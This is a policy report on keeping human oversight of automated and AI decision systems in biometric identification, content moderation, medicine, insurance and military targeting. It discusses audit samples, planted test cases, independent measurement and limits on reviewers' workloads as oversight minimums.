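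The Act is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on a street camera with a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Suppose the software produces 1,000 matches, 100 of them wrong, and each of two checkers catches 80% of the wrong matches but also rejects 5% of the correct ones. If the checkers' errors are independent, about 4 wrong matches and 812 correct ones would pass both checks.

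| | Wrong matches that remain | Correct matches that remain |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 100 | 900 |
| One person | 20 | 855 |
| Two people, whose mistakes are unrelated | 4 | 812 |

The second checker removes 16 more wrong matches but also 43 correct ones. That may be worthwhile if a wrong match would lead to an innocent person's arrest. But if the same lookalikes fool both checkers, all 20 wrong matches could remain. The London police officers who overrated their software's matches might have gained little from a second check by a colleague who trusted the software as much as they did.

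EU or national lawmakers can also exempt policing, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person requirement where they consider it disproportionate. A wrong match can do some of the worst damage in these fields.

None of these duties has yet applied. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment took effect six days earlier. National Law Review reported in July that the amendment postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring and biometric identification, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. The delay gives companies time to prepare, but it also means there is no evidence yet on whether Article 14 produces real oversight. Organisations that dismiss their reviewers before 2027 may have to rebuild those teams.

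### Complaints and error rates on online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act lets platforms remove posts automatically, but qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints about those removals, and platforms may not make these decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". The Act exempts small companies from these rules. In its worldwide plans, Meta doesn't promise that a person will decide every ordinary appeal, so its European users have a stronger claim to human review than its users elsewhere.

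A platform could still interpret "supervise" loosely. One employee might watch a dashboard while a language model rejects thousands of complaints, and intervene only when the numbers look strange. This would defeat much of the purpose of a complaint, because the employee would never learn what the user thought the first decision had missed.

Platforms must also publish indicators of their automated systems' accuracy and possible rate of error, and the largest must break these down by official EU language. That breakdown could show whether Meta's models do worse outside English, at least in European languages. But the Act itself doesn't specify how to calculate the error rate, so a platform could divide its wrong removals by all posts instead of by all removals.

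### Medical devices and insurance denials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no general rule requiring a doctor to check a diagnostic AI's results. It judges each device on the evidence for its intended use. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist reading the images. In a trial of 900 patients at primary care clinics, the software detected 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 89.5% of the others.

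The company had tested the software for the job it would do, in the kind of clinic that would use it. Patients with a positive result are referred to an eye specialist, so only negative results go unchecked. Vara's European certification and Utah's regulatory waiver for prescription renewals also allowed doctors a smaller role on the basis of evidence, though the evidence in Utah was much weaker.

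Human involvement can also reduce the evidence a company needs. Under a 2016 American law, some software that advises doctors is not regulated as a medical device if the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In January 2026 the FDA extended this lighter treatment to some software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. If busy doctors accept the advice without reviewing it, patients are treated on recommendations that neither the regulator nor their doctor has checked.

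Since January 2025, California has had a fixed rule that health insurers' software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Only a physician or another qualified professional may do that, after considering the patient's history and circumstances. Software may still approve a request on its own. State insurance law, including this rule, largely doesn't apply to employers that fund their own health plans.

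The requirement to consider the individual patient addresses a known problem, in which doctors sign off on decisions without reviewing the case. In 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's description of its process. No doctor could consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, but a regulator would need the insurer's time records to prove a violation.

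### American policy on autonomous weapons

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy that dates from 2012 and was last revised in January 2023. It binds the US armed forces and requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the policy bans no autonomous weapons and doesn't require manual control. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon that then picks its own targets. Many people mistakenly believe that the policy requires a person to approve each attack. The US government calls "appropriate" a flexible term that can mean different things for different weapons.

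Instead, the directive relies heavily on testing. A weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt, which is a better standard than accuracy on undisguised targets. If the system changes, for example because it keeps learning, the military must test it again. Senior officials must review and approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need", but the Pentagon must now notify Congress of any waiver. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review.

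The directive's definitions allow a token human check. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that a human operator has selected. The definition sets no minimum time for that choice, so a missile fired at a target that an AI suggested and an officer accepted after 20 seconds would seem to qualify. Software that only draws up target lists may fall outside the directive, because the directive excludes systems that are not weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. That would make it harder to avoid the rules by putting a brief human step between two automated ones.

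In June 2026, President Trump ordered the directive updated within 90 days and reviewed yearly after that. The deadline passed in early September, and no new text appears to be public. In June a Pentagon official told the Washington news site NOTUS that a human had always been in the loop under the directive (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The military may work that way, but the directive doesn't require it.

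A Senate committee has proposed putting parts of the policy into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), systems would have to let people intervene and keep records of how they chose targets, and failures and near misses would go into a database. The bill would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, whatever its record. But it would leave "appropriate" judgement largely undefined and urge the military to make the most of autonomous weapons. It would also give the Pentagon's independent testing office more work, though the administration proposed to cut that office's budget by two thirds. Weaker testing would weaken any rule that depends on test results. Congress was still working on the annual defence bill in early December.

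### International talks

No treaty specifically requires a person to approve the use of force. The 128 countries in the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 and can act only by consensus. In August the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from a draft that government experts had been preparing.

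The UN conference on autonomous weapons in Geneva ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Most states there wanted one, but Russia objected, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The states agreed only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the talks will continue until 2028. The existing laws of war still apply, but armies disagree about how much human judgement those laws require.

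The US government opposes a ban on autonomous weapons, partly because of accuracy. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government paper which argued that automated targeting could hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. Better test results would strengthen that argument, but they wouldn't satisfy states that object to machines deciding whom to kill.

The United States and China may have agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to this when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks recorded it. Without a text, "involved" could mean approving each strike or just setting the aims of a campaign, and neither side can hold the other to it. In 2024, the White House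 did publish a narrower understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Do fixed requirements block better decisions?

Companies can object that requiring human oversight regardless of a model's performance will eventually harm the people the law was meant to help. If a model becomes more accurate than doctors or loan officers, a duty to involve them may delay treatment, raise the cost of credit and bring back human bias. This would be a strong objection to a law that required a doctor to approve every scan in a region with almost no doctors.

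Most of the fixed rules are much narrower than that. California's insurers can let software approve requests immediately and send only the rest to a clinician. The clinician can overturn a denial the software would have made, but can't block care it has already approved. The Digital Services Act requires staff only when a user complains, so it doesn't slow the first removal of a dangerous post. A lender that offers human intervention on request has to review only the refusals that applicants dispute.

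This answer doesn't fully remove the objection. Staff may believe some applicants more readily than others, making the results less fair even if each reversal helps the person who asked. Requiring two people to give prior approval will also sometimes delay identifying a dangerous suspect. Lawmakers who keep such rules accept these drawbacks because they value people's ability to challenge a decision, or want to avoid wrongful arrests. The FDA's approach avoids some of the drawbacks by letting a device work alone after a suitable trial, but it protects patients only if the trial measured the right errors and the device keeps performing as it did then.

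## Designing a minimum that better statistics cannot remove

The trial that let IDx-DR work without an eye specialist had 900 patients, enough to show how often the software misses common disease but far too few to reveal a mistake that happens once in 10,000 patients. An oversight minimum is an amount or kind of human oversight that must remain however good the reported performance is. It makes most sense for failures that a test could not have found, and for needs that an error rate doesn't measure. It also has to stay affordable as budgets shrink and the number of decisions grows, or managers will cut it because of its cost.

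### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system handles *n* independent cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

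*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read a report of zero complications.

| Cases without a failure | Highest failure rate they leave plausible | Failures per 100,000 decisions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
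| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

If 250 renewals in one of Utah's drug groups caused no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1.2%, or one renewal in 83. This upper bound assumes that the test cases resemble the cases in actual use and that someone recognises every failure. If the checkers notice only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 2.4%.

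The 1.2% bound is not a best guess at the failure rate, and a regulator who has seen ten similar devices do well has good reason to expect a lower one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the bound for the sake of caution can backfire in later decisions, and recommends combining the data with everything else that is known.

But prior knowledge has to be very strong to make up for a short test. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered an observer who knows nothing about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing. The observer should give only even odds that it will run for another 1,000 hours without failing. To conclude from the same test that the program will probably last a million hours, the observer must have more or less believed that beforehand. People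 who disagree about whether an AI system can work alone often disagree about that prior belief.

Testing for very rare failures is impractically slow. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers a flight system that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testing one copy would take more than 1.1 million years, on average, to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

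An AI that judges posts or loan applications can get through test cases much faster than an aircraft can accumulate flight hours, but someone still has to decide whether each answer is right. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back after two decades and found that cheap computing had made far longer tests feasible. Doubts had shifted to other matters, such as whether the method for judging answers could be trusted. That method is often a person's judgment when a post is disputed or a scan is unclear. At two minutes a case, judging 30,000 cases takes 1,000 hours. Showing that failures happen less than once in a million decisions takes 3 million cases and 100,000 hours, more than 50 people's work for a year.

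The evidence also goes out of date. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper points out that an attempt to fix one fault can introduce another, and that only a long run without failures can show that it didn't. A company that replaces its model every three months never has more than three months of evidence about the current model, unless it can show that the old results carry over.

None of this proves that people are safer. Nobody has shown that human reviewers make severe errors less than once in 100,000 decisions either. The same paper notes that human surgeons fail often enough that even a moderately dependable surgical robot would reduce the risk. The limits of testing are a reason to keep looking for rare failures after a system goes into use, but this doesn't always require a person to review every case.

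### A permanent audit sample

People can keep checking the machine with the least effort by judging a random sample of cases without seeing its answers. The precision of the result depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the total number of decisions. An audit of 1,000 cases is about as precise for 10 million decisions as for 100,000, so the sample doesn't have to grow with the service.

Suppose a service makes 10 million decisions a day and audits 1,000 of them. Real volumes can be higher. Meta once told the Oversight Board that it made about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its rules, and the Board calculated that even 99% accuracy would leave a million mistakes. The table compares an ordinary error, which affects 2% of decisions, with a severe one that occurs once in 100,000.

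| | Ordinary error | Severe error |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per day | 200,000 | 100 |
| Errors expected in the day's sample | 20 | 0.01 |
| Chance that the sample contains at least one | Almost 100% | 1% |
| Average wait until the audit finds one | Less than a day | 100 days |

The audit measures the ordinary error rate well. On 19 days out of 20, its estimate will fall between about 1.1% and 2.9%, and after 30 days the range narrows to 1.8–2.2%. If the rate doubled, the audit would probably show it the same day. At two minutes a case, the work would take about five people.

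The same audit is nearly useless for detecting the severe error. By the time it found one, about 10,000 would have happened. If a month's sample of 30,000 cases contained no severe errors, the service could conclude only, by the rule of three, that it probably makes fewer than 1,000 a day. To find one a day on average, it would have to audit 100,000 decisions daily, which would take more than 470 people.

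Better accuracy makes auditing harder. If the ordinary error rate falls from 2% to 0.1%, a daily sample of 1,000 decisions will contain only one real error on average. If the auditors misjudge 2% of correct decisions, they will report about 20 false errors for each real one, and a second person will have to settle the disagreements. The audit therefore needs more cases or more careful auditors as the system improves, but an organisation that sets its audit budget by the accuracy figure will spend less on it.

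US law already sets a fixed audit for people who read Pap smears, the cell samples used to screen for cervical cancer. Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require laboratories to recheck at least 10% of the cases their staff read as negative, even when those staff have excellent records. The laboratory must choose the cases at random, include some from women at higher risk, and finish the recheck before it reports the results.

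Such a rule can come to cover fewer cases, as happened with AutoPap, a machine that screens Pap smears. The FDA approved it in 1995 as a quality control system, and laboratories used it to recheck slides that technicians had called negative. The manufacturer then wanted it to clear some slides before any person had seen them. According to Citeline's *In Brief*, an FDA advisory panel rejected this in September 1996, and the company returned with data from about 31,500 slides. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* reports that, in a study of more than 25,000 slides, AutoPap was more accurate overall than the standard practice at the time. In May 1998 the FDA let it clear up to 25% of slides with no human review.

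The FDA attached conditions that didn't depend on the machine's later performance. Under the approval, reproduced in *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, the system must send at least 15% of slides for a second manual review, and laboratories can't use it on slides they consider high-risk. But the regulation's 10% recheck applies to cases that qualified individuals have read as negative. On a plain reading, it doesn't cover slides that the machine clears alone, for which the regulation mainly requires laboratories to follow the manufacturer's instructions. A better rule would define the audit by the type of decision, whether a person or a machine makes it.

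Audits can also weaken without any change in the rules. Auditors may start looking at the machine's answer to save time, or a manager may let another model judge the cases. The organisation can guard against both by hiding the machine's answers until the auditors have recorded their own, and by reporting how many cases people judged without a model's help.

### Looking where errors do the most harm

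The service in the example could find more of its severe errors without hiring anyone. Suppose 1% of its decisions, such as those about threats or children, contain 80 of the day's 100 severe errors. If the auditors take half of their 1,000 cases from this group, they will find a severe error about every two and a half days instead of every 100 days. The other 500 cases still give a usable estimate of the ordinary error rate, though the margin of error widens from about 0.9 to 1.2 percentage points.

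This works only if the organisation knows where severe errors occur. Twenty of the 100 fall outside the group, and a new trick by scammers could add hundreds more. If the same model both picks the high-risk cases and decides them, it may miss a threat both times. So the random sample has to continue, even when it seems to find little.

Auditors can also start from a known harm and work backwards. When a woman is found to have cervical cancer or a serious precursor, American laboratories must re-examine any of her negative slides from the previous five years that they still have. This finds rare misses far more efficiently than random sampling, because it begins with people in whom a miss is likely. A platform could do the same after a violent attack by checking how it had handled the attacker's earlier posts. The method works only if the harm comes to light, so it would do little for people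 a lender wrongly refused.

Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* describes extra human review for some posts that staff or software have flagged as breaking the rules, where a wrongful removal would be especially damaging. The Oversight Board found that the volume could exceed Meta's capacity, so posts stayed up in a backlog while they were spreading fastest. The Board was also concerned about favourable treatment of powerful users, and Meta gave it no evidence of tracking whether these decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones. An organisation should choose cases for extra review by the harm an error would do, and then check whether the review helps.

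Regulators can keep the riskiest cases away from the machine. One example is AutoPap's exclusion of high-risk slides. Another is Vara's certificate, which covers only organised screening, not patients with symptoms, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. Such exclusions are a minor burden while the excluded group is small, but a company that wants a larger market has a strong incentive to ask for a wider certificate.

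### Planted cases that test the reviewers

Where people still review a machine's decisions, somebody has to measure their performance as well as audit the machine. Airports do this by inserting stored images of guns, knives and bombs into the X-rays of real bags. A screener who spots a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the image was inserted. Under European rules, screeners who find too few must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

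*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, covers about 1.2 million tests in which 728 screeners at one European airport were shown planted images of prohibited items over four years. These images appeared in 2.9% of bags. Roughly 100 test images per screener were enough for a first comparison between screeners, but decisions about someone's job required more. Screeners who found more of the planted images also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them.

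The screeners scored higher on the planted images than in the covert tests, where they found 79% of the items. Some of the planted images may be too easy. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), screeners judged that 34% of a sample of images had visible flaws or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

The tests also became less informative over time. As the average score approached the maximum, screeners became harder to tell apart, and the number of images needed for the same reliability rose from 93 to 189. The screeners may have improved or learned to recognise the pictures. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easy images when the average score nears 90%.

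If a reviewer of an AI's decisions handles 150 cases a day and 2% of them are planted errors, collecting 100 results takes about seven weeks and uses 2% of the reviewer's time.

Content moderators already work with planted cases. The Trust & Safety Professional Association's guide *Content Moderation Quality Assurance* warns that planted cases must look exactly like ordinary ones. That is difficult when reviewers normally check a user's history, or when the planted case is an old one involving a danger that has since passed. In medicine and war, the software must also withdraw the planted case before anyone acts on it, because a fake prescription that reached a pharmacy, for example, would be a new hazard.

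Planted cases can include only mistakes somebody already knows about. A reviewer who catches all of them may still miss a new kind of fraud, so the planted cases should be updated with new errors as auditors find them.

### Measurement by someone who gains nothing from the cuts

Whoever measures the errors can influence the result through choices such as which cases to leave out and what to count as a mistake. The staff who checked Lavender's sample belonged to an army that wanted more targets, and the doctors who reviewed Utah's renewals worked for the company selling the service. Neither fact shows that anyone cheated. Reviewers whose jobs are at stake have an interest in finding more errors, so they shouldn't be the only ones measuring either.

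Outside experts who see only the plan for an audit can usefully check its method, but they can't confirm its numbers. Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) describes how an advisory group examined the company's audits of its own accuracy. The group judged them well designed, provided that Facebook carried them out as it had described.

To confirm the company's accuracy statistics, the outsider would draw a sample from a complete log of the system's past decisions. The company would not know in advance which cases the outsider would pick, and it would not get the answers in time to train the model on them. IIHS's recount of Waymo's crashes was a similar check. Checks involving medical records or military intelligence would require an outsider with a duty of confidentiality or a security clearance, which adds delay and expense.

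An auditor can lose its independence over time when the company pays it and decides whether to renew its contract. A regulator could instead choose the auditor and charge the company a fee. Even then, the company might gradually restrict what the auditor can see, so the published report should state how many decisions were missing from the log.

### Automatic return and the staff it requires

An audit has no effect if managers can explain away the problems it finds. Vara's monitoring system, ATMON, removes some of that discretion by automatically returning a site's scans to radiologists when the figures fall outside set limits. Vara says it has tracked every case in clinical use since 2019 and that this safety system made the certification possible.

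Setting the limits is the hard part. A site that finds about 134 cancers a year finds 33 or 34 in a quarter. Suppose the software returns scans to radiologists whenever detection falls by 20% in a quarter. Chance alone would trigger this in about one quarter in nine, and the rule would miss a real 20% fall about half the time. Vara's announcement gives no figures for its current limits. After several false alarms, a clinic short of radiologists would want wider limits, so any change should require a regulator's approval.

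Vara also presents ATMON as meeting the EU AI Act's requirement for human oversight. Software that calls people back is weak oversight unless people also check that it calls them in time. Radiologists could check this by reading a small random share of the scans the AI has cleared at each site.

The fallback also needs radiologists. In the Córdoba trial, AI cut the reading work by 63.6%. If a clinic reduced its staff to match and then had to return to full reading, the remaining radiologists would suddenly have almost three times as much work. Vara compares its system to an autopilot that hands control back to experienced pilots in critical situations. This also happened on Air France Flight 447, whose pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring the automation.

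In screening, keeping radiologists in reserve seems feasible. Vara says its platform handles more than 250,000 screenings a month. If the AI cleared half of them and had to stop everywhere at once, radiologists would have to read those 125,000 screenings twice, adding 250,000 readings. At an assumed minute each, that is about 4,200 hours, or the monthly work of about 28 full-time radiologists across the country.

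The service with 10 million decisions a day can't have people review every case, because at 30 seconds each that would take almost 12,000 people. It could keep about 120 people to review the 100,000 daily decisions with the most at stake, and delay the others or decide them by simpler rules.

Idle staff are an obvious target for cuts, so the reserve staff should have regular work. They could judge the audit sample and hear appeals, which would also keep them in practice. The organisation could test the arrangement by switching the AI off at one site for a day as a drill.

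### Appeals and prior approval

An appeals process requires no human review until someone complains. To count as a minimum, an appeal has to reach a person who has time to read the case and can reverse the decision without the machine's agreement. Appeals also provide evidence of the quality of moderation, and TSPA lists them as a common way to judge it.

A company can keep a formal right to appeal but weaken it by hiding the button, letting a model write the replies or taking so long that people give up. It may then cite the falling number of complaints as a sign of quality. An audit can expose this by comparing successful appeals with the estimated number of wrong removals. If auditors estimate that a platform wrongly removes 5,000 posts a day, and users win 500 appeals a day, appeals are correcting only a tenth of the wrong removals.

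Prior approval causes the most delay, because every case has to wait for a person. It makes sense mainly for acts that nobody can undo, such as a strike on a house or the supply of a drug that could do permanent harm. It is also easy to weaken. An officer with 20 seconds per target still approves each one but has little time to check it, and a company can avoid the requirement by classifying an act as reversible.

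A limit on each reviewer's workload would help. Under the Pap smear rules, nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and those 100 must be spread over at least eight hours, which leaves almost five minutes per slide. The 100-slide limit is an absolute maximum, and laboratories may not use it as a target. Each person also has an individual limit, based partly on the results of the 10% recheck, and a supervisor must reassess that limit every six months.

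A limit on how many irreversible acts each person may approve keeps the total from outgrowing the number of people available to consider them. If an army has 50 trained officers and allows each to approve at most 20 targets a day, it can't attack more than 1,000 a day. Commanders will object that the limit could get people killed in a fast-moving battle, and they would be right in the case of incoming missiles. The objection is much weaker for a planned strike on a building that has been in a database for years.

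### Who may lower the minimum

A company can abolish a minimum it sets for itself, so the minimum is safer in a law, licence or contract. A number of cases, minutes or staff is safer than a word like "meaningful", which people can interpret more loosely each year. The minimum also needs a penalty for violations. Under US regulations (GPO, 2012), a laboratory that lets staff skip the required proficiency tests for reading Pap smears can lose permission to do that work and, in some cases, its Medicare payments for it.

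A permanent rule could waste money once a system becomes extremely good. This is a much stronger objection to prior approval than to the audit sample, which in the example takes five people for 10 million decisions a day. Prior approval can delay treatment and may stop finding errors. An outside body should be able to relax the prior approval requirement, but not because of the accuracy figure alone.

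Better evidence would come from the check itself. Suppose reviewers approve 30,000 acts in advance and never find a severe error made by the machine. The machine may be very safe, or the reviewers may be missing its errors. If they also caught nearly all the severe errors planted among those cases, the first explanation is much more likely, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one in 10,000 on the rate of severe errors. The outside body would then have to decide whether that is low enough for that kind of act, and the audit would continue either way.

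The table sets the minimums against the four fields. "Proposed" marks an idea with no well-documented example in that field.

| Minimum | Military targeting | Content moderation | Medicine | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent audit sample | Proposed; one sample reported in Gaza | In use at Meta and Pinterest, partly with AI labels | In use for Pap smears that people read; planned in Utah | Proposed, through random loan approvals |
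| Heavier checks where harm is worst | Proposed | In use at Meta for some removals | In use for high-risk Pap smears | Proposed |
| Planted cases | Proposed | In use | Proposed; Pap smear readers take separate tests | Proposed |
| Independent measurement | In use for some weapons, through the Pentagon's testing office | Partly in use; outsiders have reviewed methods | In use, as in hospital studies of Epic's model | Used at Upstart until 2024 |
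| Automatic return to full review | Proposed | Proposed | Part of Vara's certified system | Proposed |
| Trained reserve staff | Proposed | Proposed; YouTube still had its reviewers in 2020 | Proposed; most radiologists are still in post | Proposed |
| Appeal to a person | None before a strike | EU law requires staff to supervise complaints | Utah's AI passes doubtful renewals to a doctor | A legal right in the EU and UK |
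| Prior approval of irreversible acts | US practice, officials say, but not required | In use at Meta for reports to the police | In use in Utah's first phase | Little need, since a lender can reverse a refusal |
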